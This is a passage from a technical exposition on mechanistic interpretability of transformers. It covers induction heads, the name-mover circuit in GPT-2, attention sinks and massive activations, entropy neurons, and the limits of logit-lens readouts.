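The logit lens gives exactly the same readout before and after the head. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of zero for every token at every position.

A second head, in a later layer, compares the current token with the tag at each position. Its score is 5 if they match and 0 if they don't. At the third position, the current token is "cat", and only the second position's tag matches it. The head adds twice the identity coordinates of whatever it attends to. The table shows the result with and without the first head.

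| Previous-token head | Attention to positions 1, 2, 3 | Final logits for cat, dog, the | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 1.03, 1.97, 1.50 | dog |
| Removed | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.33, 0.67, 1.50 | cat |

Without the tags, every position gets the same score, so the second head averages over the text and mostly copies "cat". Removing the first head changes the lead of "dog" over "cat" from 0.95 to −1.67, although the head's direct effect is zero.

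The J-lens accounts for effects on later positions, but it would not reveal the tag either. The tag at the second position means "the previous token was cat". It raises the logit of "dog" only because "dog" is the token at that position. In the text "cat the cat", the same tag would raise the logit of "the". Averaging over many texts might link the tag weakly to words that often follow "cat", but this would not identify it as a record of the previous token. The tag has no effect in the version of the J-lens that holds attention patterns fixed, because it influences the output only through attention weights.

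In this constructed example, a lens shows no trace of the tag. A real previous-token head may write partly along output vectors, and a lens would then show some trace of the tag. The example proves only that a head can be essential to a prediction without changing any readout.

### How one head changes where another attends

The toy heads also show why a token table can miss the rule a head follows. In blocks of two coordinates, let $P$ be the OV circuit of the previous-token head and $M$ the QK circuit of the second head:

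$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\I&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=5\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad MP=5\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Token embeddings have no tag, so every entry in the token table for $M$ alone is zero. The rule appears only in the product $MP$, which matches each token with itself.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head changes the keys of the later one. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition it changes the content that the later head moves. They measure K-composition by the size of the product relative to the sizes of its factors,

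$$\frac{\lVert MP\rVert_F}{\lVert M\rVert_F\,\lVert P\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition uses $M^{\top}$ in place of $M$, and V-composition uses the later head's OV circuit. The toy heads score 0.71 for K-composition and 0 for the other two.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found significant K-composition between one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and a few second-layer heads. They found no significant Q- or V-composition. A software bug affected their original diagram of these scores, but two further checks support the mechanism. The combined matrices corresponding to $MP$ had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected for a circuit that matches tokens with themselves. The second-layer heads also attended to the right positions in repeated sequences of random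 tokens.

The same algebra can explain an individual attention score. Suppose the destination state is a sum of parts $u_a$ and the source state a sum of parts $v_b$. Then the score, leaving out the scaling, is a sum over pairs:

$$h_i^{\top}M\,h_j=\sum_{a,b}u_a^{\top}M\,v_b.$$

In the toy model, the score between the third and second positions has four terms, and the only nonzero one pairs the embedding of the current "cat" with the tag at "dog". The parts can also be SAE features. The sum then shows which pairs of features make a head attend to a position, even if neither feature corresponds to a word. But if each position has 50 active features, every pair of positions has 2,500 terms. A large term also doesn't explain the attention pattern if it is equally large for every source position, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax.

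### Induction heads

The second toy head is an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). After "A B … A", it therefore makes "B" more likely, whatever A and B are.

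An induction head's QK circuit compares the current token with each earlier position's record of the token before it. Olsson and colleagues note that the attended token's own identity is almost irrelevant to the attention score. The OV circuit, however, copies that identity. A lens can therefore show the copied token once the head has written it, but not the match that led the head to attend there. The logit lens showed a similar pattern when GPT-2 repeated the word "plasma".

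Copying is much more common than matching. Elhage and colleagues used an eigenvalue test to class 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured prefix matching in Llama-3-8B as a head's average attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Only about 3 per cent of the model's 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or higher, though some scored as high as 0.98. The study selects induction heads by this score alone, because heads with no particular role in induction often copy too. Induction heads therefore differ from other heads mainly in their QK circuits, which vocabulary projection shows less well.

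Some models find the position in another way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that work in three steps:

1. An earlier head attends from the current token to a previous copy of it.
2. That head's OV circuit copies the position vector of the previous copy into the current position.
3. The induction head rotates this position vector one step forward and attends to the position it now matches.

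In GPT-2, the two heads communicate through a position rather than a token identity, as in the toy model. Both mechanisms produce the same attention pattern and copy the same token, so neither the pattern nor a readout of the copied token can distinguish them. The GPT-2 mechanism requires position vectors in the residual stream, so models with rotary position embeddings can't use it.

Models may develop some prefix matching even when training does not reward copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that ignores the model's errors on tokens an induction head could predict. Prefix matching weakened but did not disappear, possibly because a record of the previous token is useful for other purposes and later heads can use it once it exists. To test this, the researchers took a layer's output from a model that had already developed previous-token heads and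 inserted it into an untrained model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.122, but some of the heads that responded were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. Random initial weights may therefore help determine which heads become induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. In small models without MLPs, removing these heads greatly reduced the improvement. For large models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same point in training. They acknowledge that other kinds of composition could also develop at that point.

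They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy random tokens but take part in more abstract tasks:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text exactly | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The pattern-matching head worked on lists in which each line ends with a number for its type, such as 0 for a month with an animal ("June lion: 0") and 3 for a colour with a fruit ("blue cherry: 3"). It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. The translation head attends to the word that should come next in the other language, but it doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. If so, direct logit attribution would understate the head's role, even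 though translation is a semantic task.

### Passing on the position of a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does the name-completion task from the previous section. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the correct completion is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3 per cent of such prompts, and the average difference is 3.56.

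Their main tool, path patching, replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, but only along chosen routes through the model. It can measure a head's direct effect on the logits, or its effect on the queries, keys or values of another head. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. The table shows what the main groups do in the example sentence.

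| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | the last token | second "John" | which position and name to avoid |
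| Name mover heads | the last token | "Mary" | the name "Mary" |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" refers to John, the subject of the second clause. These heads change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and therefore more to "Mary".

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, have a large direct effect on the choice between the two names. Three are name movers, which favour the correct name, "Mary", and two others, including the copy-suppression head 10.7, work against it. Direct logit attribution would therefore find the name movers but largely miss the heads that determine which name they copy.

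The name movers' OV circuits are easy to read. Wang and colleagues took the state at a name after the first MLP, applied a name mover's OV circuit and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The name movers' QK circuits depend on a signal from the S-inhibition heads, much of which is not a name.

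To find out what the signal contains, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Some swapped the two names in the first clause, some changed which name was repeated, and some used random names. The table shows the correct name's average lead in logits.

| Name in the signal | Correct position | Exchanged position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
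| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the position is wrong, the model prefers the wrong name even if the signal contains the right name to avoid. When the position is right, it still prefers the correct name even if the signal contains the wrong one. A simple formula fits all six results with an average error of 7 per cent of the original lead:

$$\text{lead}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

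Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the swapped one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name's identity. The position seems to be relative, because adding text before both occurrences of the repeated name made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the lead fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So the induction heads in this circuit act mainly as a source of position information, although they are usually defined by their ability to copy tokens.

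Wang and colleagues call such a signal a pointer, because it gives the location of information without copying the information itself. Pointers could also help with binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. In a story with several people and several drinks, a model could link each drink to the position of its owner and look up the owner's name only when needed. A lens would then show the name at the last step but not the link.

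### What the weights of duplicate-token heads show

Wang and colleagues confirmed that duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies in sequences of random tokens, but they did not test whether the QK circuit matches tokens with themselves or whether the OV circuit copies positions. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) provides some evidence about the QK circuit. Molina passed the embeddings of 100 common nouns through the QK circuits of GPT-2 small and listed the tokens that each noun matched best. This vocabulary projection directly showed the matching rule in three first-layer heads, where "time" matched "time" and "Time", and "life" and "world" matched themselves in the same way. Wang and colleagues had found that two of these heads, 0.1 and 0.10, attend to duplicates, though 0.10 does so less precisely.

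Other first-layer heads matched words that often come just before the noun, such as "lunch" for "time" and "wild" for "life". Molina found no meaningful pattern in the tokens that the nouns matched in the two deeper layers he tested. We would expect this if heads there match tags and other products of earlier layers. But when he applied SVD to the QK circuits, the query-side singular vectors of last-layer heads had recognisable themes, such as punctuation or gender words. The key-side vectors had no clear pattern.

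The OV circuits are harder to interpret from Molina's results. For most first-layer heads, including 0.1, the output for "time" projected to "time" again. But Molina added the head's output to the word's own embedding before projecting it, so a head that wrote something unreadable could have produced the same result. Projecting onto the vocabulary also could not show whether the head copies a position as well as the token.

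The account of the circuit correctly predicts one kind of error. If GPT-2 finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the clauses, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. The added sentence doesn't change who receives the drink, so these errors come from a rule about repetition.

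The circuit is incomplete. By itself, it preserves 87 per cent of the lead, but removing all three name movers from the full model reduces the lead by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensate. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. The largest difference was 3.09 logits, almost as large as the original lead, so unidentified parts of the model can also do the task.

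### Copying tokens and copying words

Some induction heads in larger models copy whole words rather than single tokens. Feucht and colleagues, who found these heads, call them concept induction heads (see the first section). They differ from token induction heads in where they attend and what they write. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. The concept heads attend to "ane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

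To identify the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used prompts in which a random sequence followed by a word $c$ occurs once and then begins again. They took each head's output just before the word was due to repeat and inserted it into a run on a prompt without the earlier copy. The head's score is the average increase in the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big(P(c_2\mid\text{head's output inserted})-P(c_2\mid\text{no insertion})\Big).$$

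A head that increases the probability of a word's second token before the model has written the first probably carries information about the whole word. In a control test with strings of random tokens, the largest effects on the second token were at least three times smaller. The heads that scored highest for copying words overlapped little with those that scored highest for copying tokens.

The concept heads' outputs don't seem to be tied to a language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of heads that carry function vectors instead changed the output language but not the meaning.

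Researchers can turn the OV circuits of both kinds of head into lenses. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) adds up the OV circuits of a set $C$ of concept heads,

$$L_C=\sum_{h\in C}W_O^{h}W_V^{h},$$

and applies the sum to a state. The result is what these heads together would copy if they attended fully to that position. The same sum over token heads gives a token lens, which brings out a word's written form instead of its meaning. These lenses are useful because a head's OV circuit selects the part of a state that the head can move, and this part can concern either meaning or spelling. The sum leaves out the QK circuits, so it contains nothing about when the heads would attend to the position.

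### Relay heads in Claude

Most of the circuits above come from small models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests on a larger scale, in Claude models, whether attention treats J-lens vectors differently from other directions. For a direction $v$, the researchers multiply $v$ by the corresponding weight matrix $W^h$ of every head in a layer and compute how much the lengths of the results vary between heads:

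$$\text{composition}(v)=\frac{\text{Var}_h\,\lVert W^{h}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\text{Var}_h\,\lVert W^{h}u\rVert\big]},$$

where $u$ is a random direction. A random direction therefore has an expected score of 1. A high score means that some heads respond to the direction much more strongly than others, as they would if they specialised in it. This differs from the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which compares two heads.

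J-lens vectors scored far higher on the value and output weights (the OV circuit) than directions unrelated to the J-space did. Their scores on the query and key weights (the QK circuit) were lower but still above those of random directions. The paper interprets this to mean that attention mostly moves content the model can put into words, while the signals that determine where it moves are somewhat less aligned with words.

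The researchers also looked for individual heads that relay such content between positions, which they call broadcast heads. They ranked the middle-layer heads by how strongly each head's OV circuit amplifies J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and by whether its output for each vector resembles that vector more than it resembles other J-lens vectors. The broadcast heads are the 1 per cent that do best on both measures. No comparable group stood out when the researchers rotated all the J-lens vectors together, preserving the angles between them, so the broadcast heads seem specific to the J-lens directions.

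They then removed these heads and compared the effects with removing equally many random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, in the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reports a concept that researchers injected | 0.09, down from 0.54 | no decrease |

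The first row partly reflects how the researchers chose the heads, because they selected heads that carry J-lens vectors and then measured the damage with the J-lens. Random heads may also write less to the stream, so removing them may disturb it less. The drop in reports of injected concepts is better evidence, because it measures the model's output rather than a lens readout. Removing the relay heads leaves most next-token predictions unchanged, which suggests that ordinary text prediction depends much less on this content. But the first two rows are not directly comparable, because a token can easily drop out of the top 25 while the most likely next token stays the same.

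Together with the smaller circuits, these results suggest that what a head moves is easier to put into words than why it attends where it does. There are exceptions, since head 10.7 and some duplicate-token heads have QK circuits that follow a readable rule, and the previous-token head in the toy model moves content that no lens would make readable. A low composition score also doesn't show that a QK signal is non-semantic, because the signal could concern meaning in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture. But a readout that shows "Mary" arriving at the end of a sentence usually won't show why the heads copied that name rather than "John".

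## Attention sinks and confidence control

An induction head is useful only when a text repeats itself. At most positions it has nothing to copy, but its attention weights must still sum to one, so it has to attend to something. In many models such a head puts nearly all its weight on the first token, from which it copies almost nothing. Researchers call a position used this way an attention sink.

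### How a head does nothing

Suppose a head can attend to three positions: the first token, "cat" and "dog". It copies $(1,0)$ from "cat", $(0,1)$ from "dog" and $(0,0)$ from the first token. The first token always gets a score of 5. Each of the other two gets 10 if it matches what the head responds to, and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | Attention to first token, "cat", "dog" | What the head writes |
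|---|---|---|
| No match, first token unavailable | none, 0.50, 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| No match | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0.007, 0.007) |
| "cat" matches | 0.007, 0.993, 0.000 | (0.993, 0.000) |

Without the first token, the head would add an average of "cat" and "dog" to the stream, although neither is relevant. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this as a gate. If the sink $s$ contributes nothing, the head's output is

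$$\text{head}(h)_i=(1-A_{is})\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde A_{ij}\,W_OW_V h_j,$$

where $\tilde A_{ij}$ are the weights on the other positions, rescaled to sum to one. In the second row the gate is 0.013, which reduces the average of $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.007,0.007)$.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker that begins every text. The marker has the smallest value vector ($W_Vh_j$, the content a head reads from position $j$), and the apostrophe has the largest.

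Barbero and colleagues found that 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average. The share was 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. The first token's meaning hardly matters, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist in sequences of random tokens.

Projecting an idle head's output onto the vocabulary correctly gives logits close to zero, because the head adds almost nothing. But a list of its top tokens would still have some token first, because the list ignores the size of the logits. The projection also does not show what would have made the head active.

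### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the first token's state also has a few enormous coordinates. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,000 and the median about 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 values were this extreme, and they always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

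Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values produce sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its state towards a particular direction.
2. An early MLP responds to that direction by writing huge values into a few coordinates. In seven models, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary triggered this when placed first.
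3. Later layers add comparatively little to these coordinates, so the values persist until one or more late layers cancel them.
4. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the state by its size. The huge coordinates dominate the result, which is therefore almost the same vector whatever the token was.
5. This vector gives the first token a nearly constant key. In some heads, most queries align better with this key than with any other, so the first token becomes the default.

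*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys attract attention through their angle to the queries, even though they have smaller norms than other tokens' keys.

Removing the massive activations from a trained model can also remove its sinks. When *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) deleted the first MLP's output at the first token in LLaMA3 8B, neither the massive activations nor the sinks appeared. This doesn't show that every model needs massive activations to form sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether they are necessary by training variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of heads that attend strongly to the sink, and perplexity measures prediction error.

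| Variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current state | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
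| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The second and third variants have sinks with much smaller activations, and the last has massive activations but few sinks. Standard models seem to use massive activations to build sinks because their form of normalisation makes this easy.

### Why sinks form

The gated variants support the view that a sink is an off switch for an attention head. When each head has a gate that depends on the current state, most sinks disappear and the model predicts text equally well. The sinks remain if the gate can't respond to the input.

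Some recent models have such a switch built in. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which absorbs attention without contributing content, and that Qwen3-Next uses gates. DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned sink, but the first token still receives substantial attention.

Barbero and colleagues explain why a model would need to switch off so many heads. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing makes the states at different positions hard to tell apart. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further to other positions when the initial marker was missing. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks at a context length of 128 tokens, but many at longer context lengths. They conclude that sinks are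 necessary for learning from long contexts.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A model trained only on predictions with long contexts should need the most protection from mixing, but it formed few sinks and had the same perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. The two experiments differed because Barbero and colleagues varied the maximum context length and kept the short contexts. Both groups think sinks limit what heads move, but they disagree about whether long contexts make this necessary.

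### What breaks without a sink

Removing an idle head usually does little harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Ablating those with the strongest sinks consistently had minimal effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Removing the sink can severely reduce accuracy, because the heads that used it then write unwanted content. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Accuracy did not change when they set the activations to their average values instead, so the model depends on these values even though they carry almost no information about the text.

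This dependence varies widely between models. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many of them in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the massive activations raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to more than 18,000, but that of Gemma-3-12B only from 5.49 to 5.52. The team found no clear way to predict which models would fail.

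How much a model relies on the initial marker also depends on its training data. Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from a small model trained with it always in first position, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained without a fixed marker, whatever token came first served as the sink, and leaving the marker out made almost no difference.

The first token's value vector matters in some heads. Fu and colleagues set it to zero in the heads of Qwen3-8B that gave the first token more than 75 per cent of their attention, and the MMLU score stayed at 75 per cent. When they set it to zero in all heads, the score fell to 50 per cent. This 25-point drop suggests that some heads with weaker sinks use the vector, although Fu and colleagues call the overall loss negligible. The drop in Qwen3-14B was only about four points.

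### Splitting the stream by what the unembedding reads

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the vector that creates the sink in LLaMA2 lies almost entirely in directions to which the unembedding matrix gives very little weight. A vocabulary projection therefore barely shows this vector, even though it is one of the largest in the model.

Cancedda applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix itself. The singular value of each direction $v_k$ in the residual stream is then the size of its effect on the logits, $\sigma_k=\lVert W_U v_k\rVert$. Cancedda sorted the directions from the largest singular value to the smallest and divided them into 20 equal bands. If $V_b$ contains the directions of band $b$, any state splits exactly into

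$$h=\sum_{b=1}^{20}V_bV_b^{\top}h.$$

Cancedda calls the last band "dark". In LLaMA2 13B, this band contains 256 of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions. The toy model's previous-token tag is an extreme case because it lies in directions whose singular values are exactly zero.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Cancedda removed bands from the output of one MLP at a time and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. Filtering had by far the largest effects in layers 0 and 3 of the 13B model, counting from zero. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the dark band through. At the first token, this MLP writes a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the dark band and remains until the last few layers erase it. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw massive activations appear in the same layer.

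Cancedda then tested whether the dark band mattered mainly because of the sink, by swapping the filtered part of each state with the corresponding part from another text instead of deleting it. The first token is the same marker in every text, so the swap changed every state except the first token's. The dark band no longer had a special effect on the loss, but filtering only the first token's state restored that effect. In this model, the dark band therefore seems to serve mainly to maintain the sink.

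A filter that keeps the dark band can remove many other directions without raising the loss much. Dropping a quarter of the directions from just above the dark band, after layer 12, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. When Cancedda removed dark directions after layer 3, the model produced repeated fragments such as "the E, the S" in response to a prompt about watching grizzly bears. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens.

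Some tokens besides the first also receive a lot of attention from many later positions. From about layer 13 onwards, their states contain an unusually large dark part, but it points in a different direction from the first token's. Cancedda could not establish whether these tokens are additional sinks. The experiments cover only the LLaMA2 base models, and sinks may form differently in other models.

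### Lowering confidence without naming a word

A large vector in directions that the unembedding ignores can still affect the output, because the final normalisation divides the whole state by its size. Take a three-dimensional stream in which the unembedding reads the first coordinate as the logit of "cat" and the second as the logit of "dog", and ignores the third. The final normalisation rescales every state to length $\sqrt{20}$. The state starts as $(4,2,0)$, which already has that length, and a neuron adds 7.75 to the third coordinate before the normalisation.

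| State before normalisation | Length | Logits for cat, dog | Probabilities for cat, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 4.47 | 4, 2 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| (4, 2, 7.75) | 8.94 | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 |

The neuron doubles the state's length, so normalisation halves both logits. "Cat" still ranks first, but the model is less confident. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits. The neuron increases the loss by 0.19 if "cat" is correct and reduces it by 0.81 if "dog" is correct.

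Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that real models contain such neurons, which they call entropy neurons. They looked in the last MLP for neurons with long output vectors that had nearly the same cosine with every token's output vector. Adding equal amounts to all logits doesn't change the probabilities, so these neurons should have had little effect. But they had kept their large weights even though training usually penalises them, which suggested that the neurons were useful in some other way.

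In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop close to zero for about the last dozen of 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. Models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, may have more such directions. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, and the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially for the last directions.

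### Separating the direct effect from the effect of normalisation

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in loss twice. The first measurement let the normalisation divisor $\sigma$ respond to the change, and the second held it at its original value. If $h$ is the original final state, $h'$ the altered one, and $\mathcal L$ the loss after unembedding, the two effects are, leaving out the other steps of normalisation,

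$$\text{total}=\mathbb E\left|\mathcal L\!\left(\frac{h}{\sigma(h)}\right)-\mathcal L\!\left(\frac{h'}{\sigma(h')}\right)\right|,\qquad
\text{direct}=\mathbb E\left|\mathcal L\!\left(\frac{h}{\sigma(h)}\right)-\mathcal L\!\left(\frac{h'}{\sigma(h)}\right)\right|.$$

This meaning of "direct" is narrower than that of Baroni and colleagues, who include the change in the divisor. In the toy model, removing the neuron while holding the divisor fixed leaves the logits at 2 and 1, so the direct effect is zero. When the divisor is allowed to change, the logits return to 4 and 2, so the total effect is not zero.

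In GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects were about the same for 100 random neurons, but the total effect was much larger for six entropy neurons. The share of the total effect due to normalisation, $1-\text{direct}/\text{total}$, was about 80 per cent for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The toy model's clean separation is therefore a good approximation for the first three models but a poor one for Pythia and Gemma 2B.

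Baroni and colleagues provide independent evidence from GPT-2 Medium. After they replaced its normalisation with a fixed linear map, ablating its three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident or underconfident more often, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034. The additional training may explain part of the neurons' decline, since they also weakened in a control model that kept its normalisation.

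### Confidence in repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model became much more confident, and one entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, became more active. When they stopped its activation from rising above its average for the original passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron was evidently limiting the model's confidence. On ordinary text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20 per cent.

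They then turned off the strongest induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token, which serves as the attention sink. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over many repeated passages, the activation stayed near 8. This average contains little information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to repetition in the text. The signal probably reaches the neuron through other heads and MLPs, because the induction heads' direct contribution to its input was often in the opposite direction.

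### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence through the logits themselves. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. The researchers identified them with a similar test that held constant the part of the logits along this frequency pattern, whereas the earlier test held the divisor constant.

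One of these neurons in Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information. Surprisingly, it makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

Like entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons have a non-semantic function, but a vocabulary projection can reveal it. Such a neuron's scores order tokens by frequency, although the top few alone may look like a meaningless list of rare words. Cancedda found that the direction with the largest singular value in LLaMA2's unembedding matrix also tracks word frequency. Frequency is therefore among the easiest properties to detect through this matrix, whereas entropy neurons write to the directions that least affect its output.

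### What a lens can register

The logit lens can show an entropy neuron's effect when applied to the states before and after the last MLP. It normalises each state, so the distribution looks flatter after the neuron fires. But this doesn't identify the neuron, since another component could flatten the distribution by lowering the top token's logit. Projecting the neuron's output vector doesn't reveal the effect, because every token gets almost the same small score. Direct logit attribution misses it too, because it holds the normalisation divisor fixed. The J-lens also fails, because its derivatives stop at the final residual stream, before the last normalisation.

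Later work has found entropy neurons in other models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions that had received further training, such as instruction tuning. Both had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons don't seem to explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested what happens when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons switched the model's answer between the two sources more often than ablating random neurons did. Rescaling all logits equally can't change which token ranks highest, so these neurons must also act in another way. They may act through the part of their output that the unembedding maps to logits or, in models with LayerNorm, through the constant term $W_U\beta$. Normalisation doesn't shrink this term, so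 it counts for more when the rest of the logits get smaller.

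## Counts, sums and task instructions

The vocabulary has no word for an idle attention head, so we would not expect a lens to reveal one. But it does include numbers, so a model could represent a count along the direction for "42" or "forty", where a lens would detect it. Models sometimes do this. In other tasks, they represent the count in a form that suits the calculation, and the lens shows no numbers.

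### Knowing when a line is full

Emails, source code and many other texts have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to decide whether each next word still fits on the line. It receives only token numbers, which don't encode the tokens' lengths in characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They rewrapped prose to a fixed maximum width between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model broke lines in the right places with high probability.

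In one prompt, lines can be up to 50 characters wide. The current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop and a space, would add ten more. That would make 52, so the model predicts a line break. This prediction requires the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

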